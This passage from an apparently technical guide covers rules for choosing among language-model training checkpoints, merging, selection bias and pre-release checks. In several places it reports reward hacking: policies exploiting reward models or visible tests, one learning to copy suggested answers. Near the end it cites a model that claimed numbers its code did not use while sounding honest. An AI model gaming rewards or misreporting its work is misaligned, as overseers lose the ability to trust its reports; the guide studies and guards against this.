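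If the two scales in Li and colleagues' results are treated as equal, this rule rejects the harmlessness-only model and ranks GAPO (5.15) far above Safe RLHF (0.05). The rule assumes that balanced gains are the goal. It works badly when one score has little room to improve, because that score will have the smallest gain at every checkpoint and its noise will determine which one is chosen.

The smaller of a checkpoint's scaled gains is also its lowest possible weighted average, because an opponent who chose the weights after seeing the gains would put all the weight on the smaller one. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses a similar idea in training. The policy receives the desired weights in its prompt, and an adversary moves the training weights towards those on which the policy performs worst. Weights fixed in advance were unreliable in the paper's experiments.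 Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it badly narrowed the range of trade-offs for humour and helpfulness.

### Letting people choose from the Pareto set

One checkpoint *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. In the example, step 200 dominates step 0 and step 400 dominates step 200, so the set consists of steps 400, 600, 800 and 1000. People can then choose among those four by reading their answers.

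Computing the Pareto set doesn't require deciding how much of one score is worth giving up for another, so it is a safe way to discard checkpoints, but it discards very few. Of the eight models that Li and colleagues list, four are in the Pareto set, including both of the models trained for a single goal. If the score being trained on is still rising when a run ends, the last checkpoint is in the set no matter how bad the other scores have become.

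The set also grows with the number of scores. If 21 checkpoints had independent random scores, the set would contain between three and four checkpoints on average with two scores each, and about seven with three. A team with ten benchmarks may find almost every checkpoint in the set. It makes more sense to combine related benchmarks first, or to apply floors to most of them and compare checkpoints on only two or three scores.

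*Olmo 3* comes close to this approach in its preference-tuning stage, where the team had to trade performance against length. They took the best-performing checkpoint for each length limit on the training data, then chose among these by comparing performance with length and by running "vibe tests", in which people try a model and judge its answers informally. In these tests, people almost always preferred the model with shorter, more direct answers, even though it scored lower on maths.

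In the reinforcement learning stage, when checkpoints tied on average score, the team gave more weight to benchmarks that don't reward longer answers. They then used a final vibe test to look for problems the benchmarks had missed. Using human judgment here is sensible, but an outsider can't repeat the choice, and the same testers may choose differently on another day. Hiding the step numbers and scores from the testers and asking them for a written reason would make the decision easier to check.

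### What happens when a collapsed checkpoint joins the list

Suppose the example run continues to step 1200, where the maths score collapses to 0.20 and the reward-model score reaches 5.0. Nobody would want this checkpoint, so ideally it would not affect the choice among the others.

| Rule | Choice up to step 1000 | Choice with step 1200 added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best maths accuracy | 400 | 400 |
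| Best reward-model score | 1000 | 1200 |
| Raw average | 1000 | 1200 |
| Average after min-max rescaling | 600 | 800 |
| Weighted average with w fixed at 3 | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy of at least 0.47, then best reward-model score | 800 | 800 |
| Accuracy within a point of the best, then best reward-model score | 600 | 600 |
| Worst-case improvement with w fixed at 3 | 600 | 600 |
| Pareto set | 400 to 1000 | 400 to 1200 |

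The raw average picks the collapsed checkpoint. Under min-max rescaling, the choice moves from step 600 to step 800, although neither checkpoint has changed.

The choice switches because the 0.20 score lowers the bottom of the maths range. This widens the range from 14 accuracy points to 38, so each point counts for much less. The reward-model range only grows from 4.6 to 5.0. The exchange rate therefore rises from 3.0 to 7.6, past the 5.6 at which step 800 overtakes step 600. The worse the collapse in maths, the less maths counts in choosing among the other checkpoints, which is the opposite of what a team would want. Subtracting the candidates' mean and dividing by their standard deviation has the same flaw and causes the same switch in this example.

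Fixing the scales before the run avoids this. For example, the team could divide accuracy gains by 15 points and reward-model gains by 5, based on the ranges in an earlier run. Then w is 3 no matter how many checkpoints the run produces.

A floor tied to the best accuracy in the run still depends on the candidates, but less harmfully, because a collapsed checkpoint can't move it. A new best checkpoint would raise the floor. For example, if an extra evaluation at step 500 gave an accuracy of 0.59, the floor would rise to 0.58 and exclude step 600.

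### The equal-weight average of Lanchantin and colleagues

For their combined runs, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by averaging the verifiable reward, which lies between 0 and 1, with a length-normalised score from the reward model Athene. Their paper doesn't give the formula for the normalisation or the typical size of the normalised score, or mention any rescaling, so we don't know how large a change in the Athene score would offset a given change in the verifiable reward.

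Two plausible versions of the normalisation pick different checkpoints in the invented run. If the normalisation divides the score by the number of tokens, and answers are about 400 tokens long, a reward-model point is worth a quarter of an accuracy point and the rule picks step 400. If it subtracts a correction for length and keeps the original units, a reward-model point is worth 100 accuracy points and the rule picks step 1000. The paper's description fits both versions, although the first gives almost no weight to chat and the second gives almost none to maths.

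The published results don't settle the question. With no floor, the rule allows any loss in maths as long as the chat reward rises enough. The run that went from maths to chat lost about 25 points on MATH500. If validation accuracy fell by as much, a rise of just over 0.25 in the chat term would have compensated. The run on mixed prompts ended with good scores on both tasks, so the rule did no visible harm there. But that run was also training on maths, which meant there was less loss in maths for the rule to allow.

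Online DPO updates depend only on which answer scored higher, so a team may not notice that its verifiable and preference scores use different units until it combines them in the rule for selecting a checkpoint.

Yin and colleagues had to deal with units earlier, during training, because they used PPO, which is affected by the size of the reward. In the two runs that mixed a verifier with a reward model, they divided the reward model's output by 20 to bring the two kinds of reward closer in size. This made one reward-model point worth 5 accuracy points. At that exchange rate, step 600 would score highest in the invented run, with step 800 close behind. Another reward model may need a very different divisor.

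### Setting weights and floors before the run

A team that chooses its weights after seeing the scores can justify almost any checkpoint. In the example, every checkpoint from step 400 to step 1000 is best at some exchange rate between the two scores. So the team has to write down the rule before the run starts, including the scales, weights, floors, tie-breaker and what to do if no checkpoint passes.

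Most people find it easier to say what a win rate is worth than what a reward-model point is worth. Suppose checkpoint B wins 60% of chat comparisons against checkpoint A. How many points of maths accuracy could B lose before the team would prefer A? If the answer is 2, the Bradley–Terry formula can convert it to an exchange rate. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 reward-model points, so w is 2 ÷ 0.41, or about 4.9 accuracy points per reward-model point. The conversion is only as accurate as the reward model's calibration. Using a judge's win rate in the selection rule avoids the conversion.

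Several people can answer separately. If their answers imply exchange rates between 2 and 5, the disagreement does not change the choice in the example. If the rates range from 2 to 9, the team disagrees about what the model is for, and it is better to discuss that before the run than when choosing between two finished checkpoints.

The natural zero for each score is the starting model's score, and the natural unit comes from an earlier run or from the question about win rates. The standard error is a poor unit because quadrupling the number of maths problems would halve it, doubling the weight of maths in the choice of checkpoint for no good reason.

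A floor can come from a product requirement or from the score of the model being replaced. In the second case, the floor should be somewhat below the old model's score, because a floor exactly at that score would reject a checkpoint with the same true accuracy about half the time through noise alone. A margin of two standard errors of the difference avoids most of these rejections. Floors work well for skills that the run doesn't train, which the team wants to keep but isn't trying to improve.

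The best way to test a rule is to apply it to the scores from an old set of checkpoints and read answers from the checkpoint it picks. If the choice is clearly bad, the team changes the rule before the new run. The team can also try somewhat higher and lower weights to see how easily the choice changes.

### Limiting the influence of a hackable score

Overoptimisation gets worse as a run goes on, so a rule that maximises the reward-model score will tend to pick the checkpoint where that score is least reliable. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ranking nine checkpoints by a proxy score alone led to a choice whose true accuracy was, on average, 12.9 points below that of the best checkpoint. Using 64 verified samples reduced the gap to 2.8 points.

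One safeguard is to cap the score:

value = accuracy in percentage points + w × the smaller of (reward-model score) and (cap)

With w at 8 and no cap, the example rule picks step 800. Capping the preference score at 3.0 moves the choice to step 600, because the rise from 3.0 to 3.8 no longer counts. With this cap, even a perfect exploit can't offset a loss of more than 24 accuracy points. A sensible cap is a score that earlier checkpoints reached while people still judged their answers to be better.

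Another safeguard is to swap the two scores in the floor rule. The original rule requires a minimum accuracy and then selects the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score, which can be hacked. In the example, with the floor at 0.47, it selects step 800. If the team instead requires a reward-model score of at least 2.5 and then selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, it chooses step 600. Hacking can still help a checkpoint pass this floor, but raising the reward-model score further gives no advantage.

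The same reasoning applies when the policy has learned to exploit a verifier. If incorrect solutions can pass the visible tests, the final choice should depend on the hidden tests. If an independent judge or a second reward model is available, its score should replace the preference score that the policy was trained on in the selection rule.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

A team can also combine checkpoints instead of choosing one. Weight averaging takes two models with the same architecture and averages each parameter:

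merged parameter = λ × parameter in A + (1 − λ) × parameter in B

If a parameter is 0.30 in one checkpoint and 0.50 in the other, an equal average sets it to 0.40. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either original. The same formula extends to any number of checkpoints, provided their mixing weights add up to 1. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) calls the merged model a "checkpoint soup" and focuses on merging two checkpoints and searching for a good λ.

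The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) traces its averaging method to stochastic weight averaging (2018). *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes Model Soups (2022), which averages several fine-tuned models, and later methods such as TIES and DARE, which try to reduce interference between the models.

Averaging helps mainly by cancelling random parameter changes between nearby checkpoints. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) provides good evidence for this from pretraining. While the learning rate was constant, the best merge beat the corresponding single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on average over 12 benchmarks. This slightly overstates the gain, because the best merge was picked from three window lengths. The gap mostly closed once the learning rate began to fall, presumably because smaller updates had already reduced the noise. The team still chose a merge as its final base model.

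The A.X K2 developers averaged their last six pretraining checkpoints, with more weight on the recent ones, and report that the merge beat all six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports testing 22 merges and keeping an unmerged checkpoint, which scored 77.39 on the English benchmarks against 77.28 for the best uniform merge. Averaging therefore doesn't always help, though the difference here is tiny.

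An online run with a constant learning rate resembles the phase of pretraining in which merging checkpoints helped most, so averaging a few checkpoints around the chosen one seems worth trying. If the maths score has been falling for 400 steps, however, averaging checkpoints from those steps won't remove the decline.

*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) merges checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run to test whether the result can beat every saved checkpoint without more training. It combines an accurate "anchor" with a "donor" that gives shorter answers and is nearly as accurate. In the invented run, the equivalent would be to merge step 400 with step 800. The merged model's scores would not simply be the averages of the two checkpoints' scores (0.55 and 2.9), because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. The merged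 model is a new candidate and has to go through the same evaluations and selection rule as the others.

Merging a trained checkpoint with the starting model can recover lost skills but weaken new ones. *CFA* tried nine mixtures of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model from before and after navigation training, and concluded that every mixture closer to the starting model lost some of the new skill. The paper was comparing merging with its own method, and it tested only one model and one task. A team with no checkpoint above its floor could still try merging before retraining, since it takes little compute.

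### Merging specialists

Instead of making one run serve two goals, a team can train one model for each and merge them. With several specialists that all started from the same model, *ACLArena* (2026) writes the merge as

merged parameters = starting parameters + Σ λₖ × (specialist k's parameters − starting parameters)

The paper considers three ways to set the weights: equal weights, a search for the best average validation score, and larger weights for skills that are lagging. The search relies on an average of scores, so it has the same problem with units as any other such average.

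Rewarded Soups (2023) applied this idea to preferences. It trains one specialist per reward and mixes their parameters in the proportions a user asks for, so a team can change the trade-off without more training. Bone Soups (2025) instead trains each specialist on a skewed mixture of the rewards. Lee and colleagues object that neither method optimises the intermediate trade-offs, and that both rely on behaviour changing smoothly as the parameters are mixed. Their single policy matched or beat merged specialists on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarising tasks, and took less than half the training time of the fastest alternative.

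For verifiable rewards, *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compared merging specialist models with mixed training and with distillation, where one new model learns from all the specialists. Merging took almost no extra compute once the specialists existed. Mixed training avoided training specialists but depended on how much data each domain received. Distillation preserved the gains in each domain but used the most compute overall, and the specialists' ability limited how good the new model could become. None of the three measurably harmed held-out skills. Merging is therefore the better first option for a team that already has good specialists, while a team starting from scratch will probably find mixed training simpler.

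Merge weights are easy to overfit. In one case in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a merge of two models with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, while a merge with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 solved 5. Such a small change seems unlikely to have halved the model's true ability, and with 50 tasks much of the difference could be chance. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) weights checkpoints by their measured scores instead of equally. In one experiment, this method beat equal weights after several attempts with different values of one setting. That is weak evidence, because the best of several attempts may have won partly by chance.

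Human comparisons may not show which weights are best either. For *PAN 2* (2026), a model that simulates environments, reviewers compared three merges of checkpoints from different training stages. The released merge had the highest rating, but its lead over the runner-up corresponds to winning only about 52.5% of comparisons, and the uncertainty interval included the possibility that the runner-up was ahead. When the evidence is this weak, equal weights or a few round values chosen in advance are as defensible as finely tuned weights.

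## How far a choice made from noisy scores can be trusted

Every score is partly luck, and the checkpoint with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had good luck. Its score therefore tends to overstate how good it is.

Suppose a run has levelled off, and ten checkpoints would each solve 57% of all problems of a certain kind. The team tests each one on its own set of 500 problems, which gives every score a standard error of 2.2 points. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the ten averages 60.4%, or 3.4 points too high. For n equally good checkpoints with independent errors,

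expected overstatement = standard error × e(n)

where e(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints it is 1.54. It grows slowly, to 1.89 for 21 checkpoints and 2.25 for 50, so halving the noise helps far more than halving the number of candidates.

### What shared problems and fresh data remove

If all the checkpoints answer the same 500 problems, an unusually easy set raises every score equally and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. Only the remaining noise can inflate the winner's score. In the MATH500 example from the section on held-out tasks, randomness in the answers contributed 1.4 of the 2.2 points of noise. With ten checkpoints, the winner's score is then too high by 2.2 points rather than 3.4, and sampling four answers per problem halves that to 1.1.

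| Equally good checkpoints | Separate problems | Same problems, one answer | Same problems, four answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that the same problems are hard for every checkpoint. If the checkpoints differ in which problems they can solve, one may score best because this set happens to suit it, and sampling more answers to the same problems won't correct that.

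Fresh data removes the overstatement because the luck that made a checkpoint win doesn't carry over to a new measurement. Sampling new answers to the old problems removes the luck in the answers, and using new problems also removes any luck in how well the old ones suited the winner. The new score is unbiased as long as the team reports it regardless of the result. If the team tests three finalists on the new problems and reports the best score, it is selecting again and the bias returns, though it is smaller with three candidates than with ten.

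Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh data corrects its overstated score, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice. The overstatement is largest when the checkpoints are equally good, and then the choice hardly matters. If one checkpoint is ten points better than the rest, it will almost always score highest, and its score will be about right.

Most runs fall between these extremes, and a team can estimate how much of the winner's lead is real:

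expected true score = average score + (variance of true scores ÷ variance of measured scores) × (winner's score − average score)

Suppose the scores of ten checkpoints average 57% with a variance of 6, and the noise in each score has a variance of 2. The true scores then have a variance of about 4, so about two-thirds of a checkpoint's lead over the average is real. A winner at 61% probably has a true score of about 59.7%. This estimate assumes roughly normal scores and ignores the order of the checkpoints. With only ten checkpoints, the variances are also rough, so the estimate can serve as a sanity check but can't replace fresh data.

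### How much the selection rule added in one study

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* recomputed its results under three selection rules. The study compares four ways of deciding where to branch off alternative answers during reinforcement learning. Two new methods branch where the model's belief about the final answer shifts most, and the other two are baselines. The researchers trained three models with each method, once on maths and once on code, and evaluated the resulting 24 runs every 20 steps.

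The main results use the checkpoint with the highest average over three benchmarks (for code, three difficulty levels). Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average by 0.52 points. This method can never give a lower average, because it takes the maximum score on each benchmark. But the three scores may come from different checkpoints, so there may be no single model that achieves all of them.

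The third rule takes every method's score at the same training budget. Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark instead raised scores by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Subtracting the 0.52 points leaves a gain of about 1.3 points for the rule behind the main results.

Not all of that is bias, because a run may really have been better at its peak than at the common budget, in which case choosing the peak is right. Only retesting the winners can separate luck from real improvement. The researchers saved some checkpoints for four of the six groups of runs, but they saved none for the maths runs of two models and took those results from the validation logs, so nobody can retest those winners.

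The gap of 1.3 to 2 points is as large as many of the differences such papers report between methods. In maths with the OLMo model, one of the new methods led the other by 23.3 to 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the common budget. In code with the Qwen model, a baseline took the lead at the common budget. The larger result, that one of the new methods had the highest maths average on all three models, held under every rule.

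### When the rule favours one method

A selection rule can make one of two equally good methods look better, most simply when that method is evaluated more often. If each score has one point of independent noise, the best of 40 evaluations overstates the true score by 2.2 points and the best of 10 by 1.5, so the method evaluated 40 times looks 0.6 points better.

Differences in noise matter more. With 20 evaluations each, one point of noise inflates the best score by 1.9 points and two points inflate it by 3.7. Noise can differ this much if a team samples four answers per problem for the baseline and only one for its own method. A method whose policy itself fluctuates more also reaches higher peaks, but those peaks may be real, so a checkpoint saved at one may still score well when retested.

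Longer training also gives a method more chances at a high score and more time to improve. In the code runs with OLMo, one new method trained for longer than the others and led the next-best method by 34.9 to 31.5. When the researchers limited every run to 440 steps, it led by only 33.1 to 31.5, so about half of its original lead depended on the extra steps.

In this study, taking the peak score slightly favoured the baselines, by about 0.3 points, although readers usually suspect that it favours the new method. The researchers had to recompute the results to find this out, and other studies could easily show the opposite.

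A fair comparison requires the same training budget, evaluation schedule and selection rule for every method, followed by a final test on fresh problems. It also requires several training runs per method, because testing on fresh problems doesn't reveal whether a good run was typical.

Luck affects the choice of checkpoint much less when the selection set is large. In *JAXNAVISIM*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer ships through recorded traffic near Singapore. They first chose checkpoints by their results on the October to December test data and reported those same results. They then repeated the evaluation properly, choosing checkpoints on the October data and testing them on the November and December data.

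With the second procedure, the share of voyages without a collision fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points for five of the learned methods. For two other methods, which kept the same models in both tables, it fell by 0.7 and 1.1 points just because the months were different. The drops are therefore little sign of selection bias, which makes sense with more than 2,400 test voyages in each of the four regions. A language-model team choosing on 100 problems can't count on the bias being this small.

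### The last policy, the best in training and the best in validation

These examples all assume that a team runs separate evaluations. Many training libraries instead return the last policy by default, or the one with the best recent training reward. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this loses on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. They trained policies with PPO, using 30 random seeds per task, and compared three rules:

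- **Last** returns the policy at the end of training.
- **Train** returns the policy with the highest average return over the 50 most recent training episodes, where the return is the total reward collected in an episode. Some of those episodes come from slightly older policies.
- **Validation** returns the policy with the highest average return over five new episodes. The researchers spaced these evaluations so that they added about 20% to the cost of training.

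To find out which policy was really best, they ran every policy in the sequence from the same 500 starting states, which were different from those used for validation. They then computed two measures:

accuracy = (selected policy's return − worst return so far) ÷ (best return − worst return so far)

efficiency = step at which the run first reached the selected policy's return ÷ steps trained

For example, suppose five successive policies have true returns of 10, 40, 70, 90 and 60. The last rule selects the fifth policy, so its accuracy is (60 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or about 0.63. The run had already passed a return of 60 at the third policy, so the efficiency is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Selecting the fourth policy would give an efficiency of 0.8 and, before accounting for evaluation time, an accuracy of 1. For the validation rule, the researchers accounted for that time by comparing the selected policy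 with the best one the run would have reached if it had spent the time on training.

Dividing each run into an early phase, a learning phase and a convergence phase gives 21 combinations of task and phase. The table shows how many of these had a median of at least 0.75 over the 30 seeds.

| Rule | Accuracy of at least 0.75 | Efficiency of at least 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
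| Train | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Validation | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

The last policy looks nearly as good as the validated one in the accuracy column, but 0.75 is a low standard. In a language-model run that improved from 47% to 57%, an accuracy of 0.75 would mean choosing a checkpoint at 54.5% and losing a quarter of the gain.

In direct comparisons, validation selected a better policy than either of the other rules about 66% of the time and tied 8% of the time, so it did worse in roughly a quarter of cases. Leaving out ties, its win rate against the last policy rose from 66% when performance had declined little to 95% with moderate decline and 100% with severe decline. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured decline, which was by how far the last policy had dropped below the best one. When that drop is large, almost any other choice beats the last policy.

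The comparison with the train rule is more informative: validation won 75%, 88% and 92% of the time as the decline grew. Echevarrieta and colleagues suggest that the training estimates come from the same episodes that produced the updates, so they can miss peaks and may be too optimistic. The train rule behaved much like the last rule overall, and the two tied 31% of the time.

The researchers chose the number of episodes and the 20% budget because they gave high accuracy on these tasks. This gives validation and train a small advantage over the last rule, which has nothing to tune.

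Echevarrieta and colleagues argue that the results depend on how much a run declines, whatever algorithm or task caused the decline. If so, they should be a reasonable guide to a language-model run that declines by a similar amount. The general ranking seems likely to hold for language models, because their performance also rises and falls when they train on their own outputs.

The numbers are much less likely to carry over to language models. The simulated robots started with random policies, and some of the worst results came from the early phase, when a policy could hardly do anything. A language model starts out competent, and its neighbouring checkpoints may differ by only a point or two. Five episodes are enough to distinguish a robot that walks from one that falls over, but detecting the difference between scores of 57% and 59% takes more than five maths problems.

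The robots' validation return also measured exactly what the researchers wanted, which a reward model's score does not. The study therefore supports running separate evaluations, but it doesn't test what happens when the scorer is wrong.

### Using the policy's uncertainty instead of a validation set

Evaluating every checkpoint costs compute, so a rule that needs only the training logs would be attractive. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed one based on the idea that success on hard questions distinguishes good checkpoints better than success on easy ones. For each checkpoint, the method works as follows:

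1. Collect the questions from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint. With eight questions per step, that makes 800, each with eight answers.
2. Compute the uncertainty of each answer as −(1/T) × Σ log p, where the sum runs over the answer's T tokens and p is the probability the policy gave to each token. Average this over the eight answers.
3. Keep the p% of questions with the highest uncertainty. (This p is a setting of the method, between 3 and 10 for the models trained on GSM8K.)
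4. Average the training reward on those questions. The checkpoint with the highest average wins.

If every token in an answer had a probability of 90%, the answer's uncertainty is 0.11, and at 50% it is 0.69. The training program already computes these probabilities, so the method doesn't require generating new answers.

The researchers trained three models with up to 1 billion parameters on three maths datasets, with three random seeds each, and saved ten checkpoints per run. They tested the selected checkpoints on four benchmarks, giving 36 comparisons. By their count, which includes near-ties, the method was best in 20.

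Many of the individual gains are well within the noise. For the smallest model trained on GSM8K, the method scored 7.5 ± 6.1 on AMC23, compared with 6.7 ± 2.9 for the last checkpoint. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds. If the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of

√((6.1² + 2.9²) ÷ 3) = 3.9 points

so the gain of 0.8 is about a fifth of its own standard error. These percentages fit a test of 40 problems, on which three runs give 120 answers. The method got nine right and the last checkpoint got eight.

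Averaging over the nine combinations of model and dataset gives a clearer picture. These are the method's average gains in points, calculated from the published results:

| Benchmark | Gain over last checkpoint | Gain over best validation reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AMC23 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The 2.8-point AMC23 gain over the last checkpoint has a standard error of about 1 point across seeds, so seed variation alone probably doesn't explain it. But all nine combinations use the same 40 problems, and the gain is only about one problem per run. The gain is small or absent on the other benchmarks except MATH-500.

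The researchers used MATH-500 to set p, so it isn't an independent test of the method. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried values from 1 to 20 and kept the one whose selected checkpoint scored highest on MATH-500. With only ten checkpoints to select from, this partly amounts to choosing a checkpoint by its test score. It also means the method had a validation set after all. When no validation set is available, the researchers recommend setting p to 3% for weaker models and 10% for stronger ones, and say that these values perform almost as well as the tuned ones.

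The score itself is also noisy, because keeping 3% of 800 questions leaves only 24. If their solve rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 6 points, and each checkpoint is scored on a different set of questions. Nguyen and colleagues report that a window of ten steps works about as well as one of 100, but keeping 3% of the 80 questions in a ten-step window leaves two or three. A score based on so few questions probably contains little information, so the similar results may mean that the choice of checkpoint made little difference in those runs.

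Surprisingly, choosing by validation reward did worse than this. But the validation sets came from the training datasets, which included school maths problems, and three of the four tests were much harder. A validation set of harder problems might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show that validation is a bad idea.

The method also ranks checkpoints by the score they were trained on, so with a preference reward it can favour the checkpoint whose policy exploits the reward most. Because the score reflects the policies from before the checkpoint was saved, the method can miss a sudden collapse. With a reliable verifier, it could help decide which checkpoints to evaluate first while using little compute.

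### Spending a small number of trusted labels

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* tested how to choose a checkpoint when a team has many scores from a proxy it doesn't trust but can collect only a few dozen trusted labels, such as human judgments or slow end-to-end tests.

The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters to solve arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right only 30% of the time. Half of the proxy score came from a small model that predicted whether the answer was right, and the other half rewarded copying the suggestion. A program could check the true result, but the checks were not free.

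There were 39 runs with nine checkpoints each, and true accuracy was measured on 512 scored answers per checkpoint. Some runs trained only on the proxy, while others mixed in verified results in various ways. In the proxy-only runs, the proxy score rose to 0.96 while accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%, because the policy had learned to copy almost every suggestion.

Choosing by the proxy alone loses an average of 12.9 points against the best checkpoint, as noted in the previous section, but the loss varies widely between runs. Choosing the last checkpoint of a proxy-only run would lose about 50 points, whereas most of the other runs ended close to their peak.

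**The doubly robust estimate.** A team could verify a few answers from each checkpoint and ignore the proxy, but it would then be throwing away hundreds of cheap scores. A doubly robust estimate uses both:

estimate = average proxy score over all answers + average of (verified result − proxy score) over the verified answers

Suppose a checkpoint has 500 answers with an average proxy score of 0.70, and the team verifies five of them at random:

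| Verified answer | Proxy score | Verified result | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| E | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The verified answers alone give an estimated accuracy of 0.60. But their average proxy score is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for all 500 answers, so the sample probably contains a larger share of good answers than the full set. The proxy also overestimates accuracy on the verified answers by 0.20. The doubly robust estimate subtracts that error from the full set's average proxy score, which gives 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

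The estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is badly wrong, as long as the team chooses the answers to verify at random. If a policy gets a proxy score of 0.95 on every answer but only 30% are right, the average difference between the verified and proxy scores will be about −0.65, and the estimate will be about 0.30. If the team is more likely to verify answers that look suspicious, it has to weight each one according to its chance of selection.

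The next table shows how many points of accuracy each way of choosing among the nine checkpoints lost on average. Every selection was repeated 200 times per run.

| Verified answers in total | Proxy alone | Verified answers alone | Doubly robust | Adaptive elimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 12.9 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 12.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
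| 512 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 12.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With 64 labels, each checkpoint gets only seven. A checkpoint that is right 95% of the time gets all seven right in 70% of samples, so several good checkpoints will often tie. The proxy probably helps by breaking those ties, as long as it is still somewhat correlated with correctness.

The advantage disappears at 512 labels. One likely reason is that this proxy scores a right answer half a point higher when it happens to match the classmate's suggestion. Once a checkpoint is almost always right, its verified results hardly vary, so the proxy adds more noise than it removes. The estimate helps only when the differences in the last column of the worked example vary less than the verified results. A team can check this with the labels it already has.

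**Adaptive elimination** is meant to save labels by verifying checkpoints in six rounds. After each round, it drops the checkpoints that are very unlikely to be the best and divides the remaining labels among the others. It did slightly worse than an even split across all nine checkpoints at almost every label budget. With 64 labels, each round provides about one label per checkpoint, which is rarely enough to rule any out. Elimination might help with far more candidates, but for nine, an even split is simpler.

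The same formula works for preferences, with people's votes as the trusted labels and a judge model as the proxy. Suppose the judge picks a checkpoint over the comparison model on 62% of 470 prompts. People vote on 60 of those prompts, chosen at random. They pick the checkpoint on 52% of the 60, and the judge picks it on 60%. The judge's rate is 8 points higher than theirs, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 8, or 54%.

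A team with more than about ten checkpoints has to narrow the list before buying labels. If it keeps only the checkpoints with the highest proxy scores, it may discard every one from before the hacking began. Keeping some from early, middle and late in the run avoids this, and including the starting model is also sensible. In two of the three proxy-only runs, the starting model was the most accurate of the nine checkpoints, so no choice of checkpoint could have made that training worthwhile.

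Using the labels during training can be better. When the reward used the same correction, with 5% of the training answers verified, final accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.2% when every answer was verified. This took about 1,260 labels, plus 4,096 to build the proxy, instead of 25,600. A team that does this still needs separate labels to choose the checkpoint.

The labels used to choose the checkpoint are also a very poor measure of its quality. With seven labels per checkpoint, each estimate could easily have a standard error of 15 points. If all nine checkpoints were equally good, the highest estimate would be about 22 points too high on average. Seven labels per checkpoint can be enough to avoid a hacked one, but reporting the chosen checkpoint's accuracy requires a new and much larger sample.

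## Checking the chosen checkpoint before release

A selection rule uses only the scores that the team collected. Before releasing a checkpoint, the team has to confirm those scores on the unseen tests and look for faults that the scores would not reveal. People need to look for these faults by reading conversations, comparing answers, testing behaviour that the run did not cover and trying the model with a small group of users.

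### Running the unseen tests once

The team runs the unseen tests on the chosen checkpoint, the starting model and any model the release would replace. It sets the pass mark before testing, for the same reason it fixes the selection rule before training.

If the checkpoint fails, trying the runner-up on the same problems raises the chance that a weak checkpoint passes by luck. Suppose a checkpoint that is slightly too weak has a 10% chance of passing. A team that tries five such checkpoints has a 41% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. To allow for a second attempt, the team can split the unseen problems in two before the run and leave the second half unopened until it is needed.

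### Reading and comparing conversations

Reading a random sample of conversations misses rare faults just as it misses rare hacks. Finding no faults in 300 conversations only rules out a fault rate above about 1%. In 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a fault in 1% of conversations would affect five million people a week.

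Skimming transcripts can also mislead. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. After skimming the transcripts the grader had marked as cheating, peralice suspected a bug in the grader because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model's code used different numbers from the ones it claimed. Readers therefore have to compare a model's claims with what it did.

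For human comparisons, the number of people matters as well as the number of votes. *PAN 2* repeated its comparison of three merged models with only matched reviewers and cases, which left 291 judgments from ten people. The order of the three models changed, and no difference was clear. Votes from one person aren't independent, just as questions that share a text passage aren't, so they count for less than their number suggests:

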